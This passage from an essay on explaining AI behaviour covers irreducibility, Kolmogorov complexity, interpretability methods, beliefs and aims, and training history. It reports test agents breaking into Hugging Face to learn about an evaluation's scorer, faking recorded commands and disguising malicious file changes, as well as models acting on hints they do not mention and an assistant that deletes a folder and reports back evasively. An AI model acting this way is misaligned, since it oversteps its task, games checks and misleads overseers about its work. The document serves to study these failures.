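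*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) reports Wolfram's argument that if we required machine learning systems to be understandable, they could not use the power of irreducible computation. The paper goes further and claims that the valuable part of a language model's abilities is exactly the part nobody can explain.

The formal definition gives little support to either claim. It concerns functions with infinitely many values, because the fastest way to produce any finite set of answers is to store and print them. A model with a limited context has only finitely many possible inputs, so the definition doesn't apply to it. Nobody could store that many answers, though, and a large network may still have no shortcut that people could use. Whether it has one depends partly on how they describe the network. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational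 Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) mentions a game whose rules allow a shortcut and an equivalent version that seems to allow none. A network that looks too complicated to understand neuron by neuron may likewise be simpler when described in other terms.

### The length of the shortest explanation

Another approach is to measure how long an explanation has to be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ used in place of the model $f$, and proves that $g$ must differ from $f$ on some input. If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $g$ could not be simpler than $f$.

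So no explanation that is simpler than the model in this sense can be accurate for every input. This matters less for a question about a single action, because Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for some inputs. Program length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. For example, eight bits specify rule 30, but people still can't foresee what it will do.

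In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that there is a limit to how much complexity anyone can prove. Take a formal system $T$ that proves only true statements, and suppose it could prove $K(x) > n$ for some string $x$ and a very large $n$. Someone could then write a program that goes through all the proofs in $T$ until it finds one of this kind, and prints the string $x$ that the proof is about. The program needs a fixed number of bits, $c$, for the search and about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, so

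$$K(x) \le c + \log_2 n \ \text{(roughly)}.$$

If $c$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 20,000, a program of about 10,015 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than 20,000. This is a contradiction, so $T$ has no such proof. Yet nearly all million-bit strings have a complexity far above 20,000, because there are too few short programs to produce them all.

In April 2026 Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applied Chaitin's argument to AI safety. Hasan combines an input, the system's output and a policy into one string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the statement that the output complies with the policy. For any fixed formal system and large enough $n$, no proof exists of

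$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant output above a given complexity.

This doesn't follow. Chaitin's theorem makes $K(x) > n$ unprovable whatever the policy is, and the argument doesn't rule out a proof of $P(x)$ alone. If the policy forbids a particular string, a program can search the reply for it, and a record of the search finding no match proves that the reply complies, however complex the reply is. Hasan's own recommendation is to attach a proof of compliance to each output, but if the conclusion were right, some compliant outputs could have no proof that the verifier would accept.

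Chaitin's theorem is more relevant to explanation, where it counts against the pessimists. In a formal system that takes only a few thousand bits to describe, nobody can prove that a particular network has no description shorter than a million bits. Researchers might fail for decades to find a short explanation and still be unable to prove that none exists.

### Predictable at a coarser scale

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether something similar works for cellular automata. They divided the cells into blocks of $N$, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a rule that the blocks themselves follow. If $A$ is the original rule, $B$ the rule for blocks and $C$ the operation of grouping cells into blocks, then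 every starting row $a$ and every number of steps $t$ must satisfy

$$C(A^{N t}a) = B^{t}\,C(a).$$

Running the detailed system and then grouping the cells must give the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the simpler system.

In rule 146, for example, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting pattern looks random. But if a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black.

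A reader can check this by hand. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier, which can come only from seven, and so on. Three in a row after a million steps therefore require an unbroken run of 2,000,003 black cells at the start. Anyone who knows this can tell from the starting row whether three black cells in a row will appear after a million steps, without computing the rows in between, even though the colour of a single cell there may be unpredictable.

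Israeli and Goldenfeld found groupings for 240 of the 256 rules, but some of them are nearly useless. One grouping for rule 110 shows only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first row. They found none for the other 16 rules, which include rule 30. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a faster algorithm to search for groupings, with blocks of up to seven cells, that turn one elementary rule into another, and also found none for these 16. It is unknown whether larger blocks would work. So a system with unpredictable details may have a simple description at a coarser scale, but people have to look for it case by case.

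The rate at which an assistant gives dangerous advice is a coarse measure, because it averages over millions of conversations. Unless dangerous replies are very rare, researchers can estimate it by sampling conversations, without explaining any of the replies.

The folder's deletion is more like the colour of a single cell, because it is one event at the end of billions of operations. But the folder's owner isn't asking about those operations. Suppose the model represented the folder's contents as temporary files, and whenever it did, it would have deleted the folder for almost any wording of the request. That would be a short explanation of the deletion, even if nobody could have predicted the exact words the assistant used to report it. Whether a model contains representations that work like this is an empirical question.

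### Testing a proposed mechanism

To find a mechanism, researchers propose roles for certain parts of a network. They then change one of those parts while the network is running and check whether the output changes as it should if the part has the proposed role.

The smallest networks in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained models, are simple enough to follow by hand. One of them reads two numbers in turn and picks out the smaller. It has ten parameters and two neurons. In a version whose weights ARC set by hand, the neurons finish with the values

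$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The score for the first number is $h_1 - h_2$, the score for the second is $h_2 - h_1$, and the network picks the number with the higher score.

Under the proposed explanation, $h_1$ measures how far the second number exceeds the first, and $h_2$ measures how far the first exceeds the second. For the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 0.7, and the network correctly picks the second number. If the explanation is right, swapping the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ should make the network pick the first number, even though its input hasn't changed. The swap changes the scores to 0.7 and −0.7, so the network does pick the first number.

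An experiment of this kind shows more than a correlation. If a neuron's value were only correlated with the difference between the two numbers, changing it would not affect the output.

Knowing which parts to test is much harder in a language model. Many neurons take part in several unrelated computations, so researchers often study directions instead of individual neurons. The values at one layer form a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a particular way of moving that point.

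### Directions that correspond to words

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic presented a method for finding directions that correspond to words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. If $h_\ell$ is this list at layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to it would affect the list at the final layer, for the same token and later ones. They averaged the result over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts:

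$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

The final list determines the score of every token in the vocabulary. The matrix $J_\ell$ therefore gives one direction for each token. A small push in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, and its output at any point is a ranked list of words.

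These words can be quite different from the text the model is writing. In one test, the researchers told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

To find out whether the model uses these directions, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". They swapped the model's values along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, left everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, such as countries and animals, always using a replacement that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

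The next experiment compared the lens directions with everything else in the model's representation of a concept. The researchers recorded the model's internal values after a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size.

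| What the researchers swapped | How often the replacement reached the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| Lens part of the concepts | 59% |
| Remainder of the concepts | 5% |
| Remainder, with the lens directions held fixed | 0% |

For the last row, the researchers fixed the model's values along the relevant lens directions to those from an ordinary run, so that no layer could rebuild the concept from the remainder. The effect then disappeared, so the remainder's small influence must have passed through the lens directions.

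In a further experiment, researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" direction to the user's message, the model reported lightning. It didn't use the word earlier in its reply, so the direction hadn't simply made the word more likely throughout the reply. The model named the added concept in most trials.

This is partly unsurprising, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the words a model produces. Changing those directions should change the model's words, and whatever is left after removing them should have less effect. The researchers acknowledge that they expected some relationship of this kind. Effects on behaviour other than naming things are stronger evidence that the directions matter. When the researchers suppressed the lens directions, the model still wrote fluently and understood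 its input, but had trouble with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations without interruptions, and removing the corresponding directions undid most of the improvement.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes the term "global workspace" from a theory of the human brain. It compares the lens directions to the few thoughts that people are aware of and can describe, in contrast to processes they don't notice, such as the brain's control of posture. The comparison concerns only function, and the researchers take no position on whether a model has experiences.

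Researchers could try the same procedure on the assistant that deleted the folder. If the lens showed "temporary" just before the delete command, they could replace it with "important" and let the assistant continue. If the assistant then kept the folder, they would have found a cause of the deletion that the folder's owner could understand. Otherwise, they would have to look for another cause. The lens might also miss the relevant concept, because its basic form covers only words that are a single token.

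### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Finding one cause of one action is much easier than explaining a whole model. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, researchers have reverse-engineered only toy models and small fragments of larger ones. AlgZoo shows how quickly complete explanations become difficult. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

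ARC's standard for explaining such a model is to match sampling when it calculates the model's accuracy from the weights. Full understanding, which ARC judges by surprise accounting, is harder still. These are three of the models that find the second-largest number:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Has ARC explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Yes |
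| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Only in part |

The ten-parameter model is the trained version of the network that picks the smaller of two numbers. Its weights are not quite ideal, so it sometimes picks the wrong number when the two are nearly equal. ARC found that two coefficients that should match differ by about one part in 2,048, and used this difference to calculate an error rate of about one in $2\pi \times 2048$, or one in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Measuring the error rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

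For this calculation, ARC checked every region of inputs in which the model behaves like a simple linear formula. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps a model takes, so this approach fails for the model with 432 parameters. For that model, ARC instead looked for the roles of individual neurons. One neuron approximately stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raises the maximum. Others store roughly what the maximum would be with one number left out, which helps with the task because, without the largest number, the second-largest is the maximum.

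The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that gets 99% of lists right, but it needs 22 neurons, while the trained model has 16. They have found roles for only five of the trained model's neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections and no obvious role, and small errors in the researchers' approximations matter more for the more complicated neurons. With this partial understanding, ARC cannot calculate the model's accuracy well enough to match sampling.

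Many people would be satisfied with less, since one can understand how an engine works without being able to calculate its fuel consumption. But the unexplained neurons are a problem for anyone who wants assurance that the model won't fail unexpectedly. The larger of OpenAI's two open models has about 270 million times as many parameters as this model.

### Finding the smallest circuit

A circuit is a set of a model's parts that can produce a behaviour by itself. Researchers usually want the smallest one because it is easiest to understand. In 2025 Federico Adolfi and colleagues showed that many versions of this search are computationally intractable in the worst case. A network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ possible sets of neurons, and unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find the smallest circuit quickly in every network. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, even checking one candidate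 is hard, because this amounts to verifying a neural network. Many versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

As with verification, these results concern the worst case, and researchers can do useful work without the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues found that some more modest versions of the problem are tractable. For a single input, for example, one can keep removing neurons until removing any one more would change the output. With 300 neurons, this takes at most about 45,000 runs, and researchers can test the resulting circuit by intervention in the usual way. However, the circuit may be far larger than the smallest one, and if it includes most of the network, it won't help anyone understand the behaviour.

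### Different mechanisms that pass the same tests

Another objection is that more than one explanation may pass the same tests. Also in 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search systematically for every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could fit several accounts of what its parts did.

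Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. One circuit could compute "$a$ or $b$, but not both", and another "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". If the network contains both circuits and either alone can produce the right output, a researcher could find the first, disable everything else, see the behaviour persist and conclude that this circuit explains it. A colleague could do the same with the second.

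More experiments can resolve this case. The behaviour continues if either circuit is disabled alone but stops if both are, so the correct explanation includes both. A folder's deletion may also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. An owner who knew about only one might wrongly believe that removing that cause would have saved the folder.

In other cases, no experiment can decide between two descriptions of a component. A component that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means true, but "or" if 0 means true. Both descriptions predict the same result for every intervention, so the choice doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to predict or change the network's behaviour.

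But the choice of description matters if people draw further conclusions from it. When the lens shows the word "trick", experiments can establish that a certain direction makes the word more likely and affects the model's behaviour, but not that the direction means to the model what "trick" means to a person. *Unboxing the Black Box* identifies this as a central problem for the field, since researchers may mistake a story they have imposed on a model for a description of how it works.

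### What a partial explanation can miss

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that these methods will not reliably detect deceptive AI. If researchers understand only part of a model and find no sign of deception there, they cannot rule out deception in the rest.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a method can miss something a model is using. They asked Claude to predict the next word of a passage where that word had to be an adjective. Claude supplied an adjective, so it must have made some use of the grammar, but the lens didn't show "adjective" anywhere in the passage. The word did appear when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next. Someone relying on the lens in the first case would have wrongly concluded that the model was not representing the grammar.

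The lens also leaves out most of what happens inside the model. The part it captures never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's internal values, and in roughly the first third of the layers it shows mostly noise. For any of these reasons, a search for words connected with deception could find nothing.

Finding such words is more informative than not finding them. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. But they already knew what was wrong with that model, so the experiment doesn't establish how often the lens would reveal a problem that nobody suspected. Nanda still recommends using interpretability alongside other safeguards, because a method that catches some deceptive models is useful even if it misses others.

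### What counts as a good explanation

Philosophers have proposed criteria by which an explanation can be good without being complete. *Evaluating Explanations* classes even the full list of a network's operations as a valid explanation, because the list is about the model itself, refers to things that really happen inside it, describes how they cause the output, and could turn out to be false. But the paper favours compact explanations in terms of the features or concepts a network has learned.

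The philosopher James Woodward emphasises that an explanation should tell us what would have happened if things had been different. The list of operations covers only what did happen, whereas the swap of "Soccer" for "Rugby" meets this standard well, at least for the model's choice of answer.

The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one can't change its details and still account for the same facts. "The assistant deleted the folder because it wanted to help" fails this test, since wanting to help would also explain keeping the folder. "It deleted the folder because it represented the contents as temporary files" does better, because researchers can change that representation and see whether the assistant still deletes the folder.

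How much an explanation clarifies also depends on the person. Zwirn suggests that understanding a process partly means being able to follow its steps in one's head, so someone with much greater mental capacity might find rule 110 obvious. An explanation that satisfies a specialist may therefore not help the owner of the folder, who needs it in familiar terms.

By these criteria, a partial mechanistic explanation could be a good answer to why the assistant deleted the folder. It only has to be accurate for requests like the one the owner made, and it could identify a change that would have prevented the deletion. It would be less useful for estimating how often the assistant gives dangerous advice, because an experiment that finds the cause of one bad reply doesn't show how common that cause is. But it can help testers choose which questions to test. If the assistant gives riskier advice when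 it represents the user as a doctor, for example, testers can collect more questions that produce this representation and count the dangerous replies.

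## Can a model be explained by its beliefs, aims and training history?

The owner of the deleted folder would probably accept an everyday explanation, such as that the assistant believed the files were temporary and wanted to free up disk space. People explain each other's actions this way without knowing anything about neurons. Whether an assistant is deceiving its users also depends on its beliefs and aims, which are both part of Ward and colleagues' definition of deception.

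### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. One assumes that a system is rational, works out what it believes and wants, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve its aims if its beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief and desire in terms of each other. On this definition, wanting something means tending to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and believing something means tending to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

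An intentional explanation, which cites a system's beliefs and aims, is useful when it predicts new behaviour with less work than a mechanistic one. Someone who leaves a queen undefended against a chess program can predict that the program will take it by assuming that the program wants to win and knows the rules. Deriving the move from the program's code could take millions of operations. The prediction from beliefs and aims is less certain, because the program may have found a better move, but it is usually right. One can also describe a thermostat as believing that a room is at 60 degrees and wanting it to be at 70, but this makes its behaviour no easier to predict, because its mechanism is just as easy to state.

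If the assistant deleted the folder because it believed the files were temporary and wanted to free up space, it should leave such folders alone when the disk is nearly empty. It should also keep this folder if the owner says that it holds family photographs. Checking each prediction takes one run of the assistant and doesn't require examining the weights.

Some philosophers think that passing such tests is all there is to having beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cites a definition on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) more cautiously treats the usefulness of such descriptions as good evidence of real agency, not as a definition of it.

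### Does talk of beliefs mislead?

*AI and World Models* (2026) rejects this kind of explanation for language models. People instinctively assume that anything they can converse with has a mind, and the paper considers this assumption false and dangerous here because, in its view, a language model contains no beliefs or feelings. The danger is real, since a user who receives a fluent apology may expect the assistant to have learned from its mistake, although its weights haven't changed. But this is an argument against attributing beliefs by instinct, and it has much less force when somebody has tested the attribution by predicting what the model will do next.

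*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts Dennett's approach but points out that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Suppose testers tell an assistant that it is a car salesman whose bonus depends on hiding a fault, and it hides the fault. It may be deceiving the customer, or it may be acting the part it thinks the testers want. An explanation that works in one conversation may fail in the next, so a claim about what a model believes should specify the contexts it covers.

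The approach can work well in a limited setting. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that, in decision problems, the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models. Other studies had reported that models' stated beliefs and their actions don't match. By the paper's own account, decision problems are a very small part of what people use language models for.

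### Reading beliefs from internal states

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) proposes looking for beliefs and aims inside the network. He calls them propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as the belief that it is hot outside. His long-term goal is a "thought logging" system that would continuously list a model's most important attitudes. For the deleted folder, the log might record the model's goal of freeing up space, its judgement that the files were temporary (with probability 0.9), and its decision to delete them.

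Finding which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to establish what it believes or wants. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we could identify the complete proposition, the model might believe it, want it to be true or merely be supposing it. Anthropic's Jacobian lens has the same limitation, because it produces a list of words.

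Chalmers combines two principles from the philosophy of mind to decide what an internal state represents: information, meaning that the state correlates with the thing it represents, and use, meaning that the state drives behaviour directed at that thing. An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues illustrates both. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a classifier to tell from the network's internal values whether a given square held a black piece. The classifier succeeded, which showed that the values carried information about the board. When the researchers changed the values to indicate a white piece instead, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, which showed that it used the information.

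The results are more mixed for language. Other researchers edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, much as if its belief had changed. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit changed something narrower than a person's belief.

Training a classifier also requires examples for which the truth is known, which are easy to get for an Othello board and much harder to get for an ordinary conversation. Existing methods mostly find states that resemble beliefs, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to detect deception. He expects the programme to take decades.

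Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by defining attitudes broadly enough that even a thermostat has them. Consciousness is a harder problem because researchers have no agreed criterion to turn into a specification. The philosopher Tom McClelland argues for agnosticism because what people know about consciousness comes from humans and other animals, and nobody can explain it deeply enough to tell whether it could also occur in a computer. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues think partial evidence is possible. They take features from scientific theories of consciousness and check which of them AI systems have. This helps only if the theories hold for machines, which McClelland doubts. Ward and colleagues define deception in a way that doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious.

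### The same behaviour with opposite aims

Stalnaker defines beliefs in terms of desires and desires in terms of beliefs, which suggests that one could change both and still account for the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether an AI system could work out what people want by watching them, but their argument applies equally to people watching an AI system.

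They describe an agent's behaviour by a policy $\pi$, which gives its action in every situation. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent wants it. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes any irrationality in how the agent chooses. A planner and a reward function together account for the behaviour if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

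Suppose an assistant always deletes temporary folders and always keeps important ones. Let $R$ be 1 for these two actions and 0 for their opposites. All of the following agents behave this way:

| Agent | Reward function | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R$ | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | $-R$ | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Reflex | Zero for everything | Follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward |

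The anti-rational agent wants to destroy important files, but it always does what it wants least. Watching it for longer wouldn't reveal this aim, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation. The reflex agent ignores its reward, so it could have any other reward function and still behave the same way. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any aim.

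Brcic and Yampolskiy classify limits on deducing preferences as a problem of indistinguishability, in which different causes produce the same data. This obstacle differs from undecidability. More computing power wouldn't overcome it, but a different kind of evidence might.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, or shortest program length. Any pair that accounts for the behaviour also provides a program for it, which runs the planner on the reward function. Conversely, anyone who has a program for the behaviour can turn it into the reflex agent by adding a few lines. For small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, therefore,

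$$K(\text{reflex}, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

No account can be much simpler than the reflex account. The rational and anti-rational accounts are about equally complex, because adding two minus signs turns either into the other. These comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is the shortest program. Including running time in the measure of complexity makes no difference to the reflex agent.

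Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is considerably more complex than the reflex, because it must describe all the person's biases. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong account.

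The result doesn't undermine the use of the intentional stance for prediction, because all three agents in the table behave identically. But it still matters which account is right, because developers often upgrade their models and the agents could behave very differently after an upgrade. If developers improved the assistant's planning, the rational agent would pursue the same aims more effectively, an anti-rational agent that became rational would start deleting important files, and the reflex agent would carry on as before.

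### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree about what somebody wants, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour they see. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The most obvious is that agents tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Chalmers thinks some version of this principle is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. A state that always steers an agent away from an outcome is hardly a desire for that outcome, so this principle rules out the anti-rational agent.

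However, the assumption doesn't settle how rational an agent is. If the assistant deletes an important folder, it may have planned badly or wanted to delete the folder. The assumption also doesn't rule out the reflex.

Another way to break the tie is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would give him a better hand than hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and believe from his confidence that he will. Alice is rational in both cases and makes the same bet for opposite aims.

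Alice's decision procedure could show whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet when the chance is above 50%, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet when the chance is below 50%, she wants Bob to win.

This works only if researchers can identify the quantity that represents Alice's chance of winning, and the values inside a neural network are not labelled. Using Chalmers's two principles, they could check whether a candidate value rises when her cards improve, and whether raising it artificially makes her match the bet. For the assistant, they could look for a state that seems to encode the aim of freeing up space. If suppressing that state stopped the deletions while the assistant still recognised temporary files, the reflex account would be much less plausible.

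### Explanation by training history

Training history can explain a behaviour by showing that training rewarded it or that the training data contained it. It can also provide evidence about a model's aims. If developers had rewarded the assistant thousands of times for freeing up disk space, it would be more plausible that the assistant aims to do so.

But a model doesn't necessarily aim at whatever its training rewarded. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about people, whose goals certainly differ from what evolution selected for. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception. Similarly, a model that developers reward for passing automated tests might end up aiming at writing good code, at passing tests by any means, or at nothing in particular. A model of any of these kinds could have earned the same reward during training.

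Experiments can establish which part of a model's training caused a behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it didn't mention. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

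To find the cause, the researchers varied the training data. A model trained on secure code didn't develop the problem. Neither did a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The flawed code therefore wasn't enough by itself to cause the change, and it also mattered that the assistant in the examples gave it to users who hadn't asked for it.

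This is strong evidence that the training caused the behaviour, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the training. It doesn't show how the training altered the network, or whether the resulting model aims at harm. The method is also hard to apply to the case of the deleted folder. The relevant training might be anywhere in trillions of tokens of text or in later reward-based training, and developers can't retrain a large model to test every possibility.

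### Inferring the motive for an attack

Investigators sometimes have to infer an AI system's motive from the records it leaves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal the evaluation's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

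METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came to a different conclusion. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This was far too much to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. For 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, the model listed every motive it could find:

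| Motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the evaluation's scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

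The model classified learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30%.

METR's other findings support this conclusion. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers that the evaluation required, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so stolen solutions would have been of little use to them. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. Their false belief explains why they went to so much trouble, which would be hard to understand from the scoring rules alone.

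METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an interest in the scorer, and it acknowledges that the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully. The two leading motives are hard to separate, because an agent might have wanted other agents' transcripts to learn about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was analysing. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded commands, although METR found only small and obvious cases.

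OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the attacking agents, so the researchers also had no access to it. With access, they could have tested the motive directly, for example by telling new agents that nobody would check their transcripts and seeing whether they lost interest in the scorer.

The investigation did not cover how training had produced these motives. One researcher said the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases during training, which could explain why they were so willing to join each other's projects. Nobody has published a test of this explanation. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and the training that led to them.

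### Can a model's stated reasoning be trusted?

METR's conclusions depend heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked. Chalmers warns that this written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes the process behind an answer, and that it probably leaves out a great deal. It may therefore be a poor thought log, even though it is already in words and often mentions goals.

He cites experiments from 2023 by Miles Turpin and colleagues. In one, they gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the results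 show that a model can act on something it never mentions.

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a suspicious motive, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none. A stated plan to cheat is more informative, especially if the model then carries it out. The agents in METR's investigation wrote openly about cheating. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

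The agents' openness in their reasoning may itself be a result of training. Many aimed to fake the record of their commands, but they didn't seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it mentions is that OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore it. If so, rewarding reasoning that looks good could make it less honest without improving the model's behavior.

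METR found that the agents rarely wrote about hiding their actions from people, as opposed to automated checks. Yet some of them wrote harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious changes to Hugging Face's files. Searching their reasoning for the word "deceive" could have missed this.

Similar evidence could help explain why the assistant that deleted the wrong folder told the owner only that all the steps had finished without an error message. It may have been hiding the mistake, it may not have noticed it, or training may have given it a habit of ending every job with that sentence. Researchers could rerun the conversation with the owner already aware of the deletion. An assistant that wanted to hide the mistake would then have no reason to be evasive, but a habit would probably persist. Researchers could also point out the missing files before the assistant reports back. If it had just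 not noticed the mistake, it should now mention it.

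## How can incomplete kinds of evidence support one judgement?

A company deciding whether to release an assistant may have to weigh a proof about the software around the model, test results, and partial findings about the model's internals and aims. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine such different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends them to AI developers, takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the argument can start.

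### A safety case for medical advice

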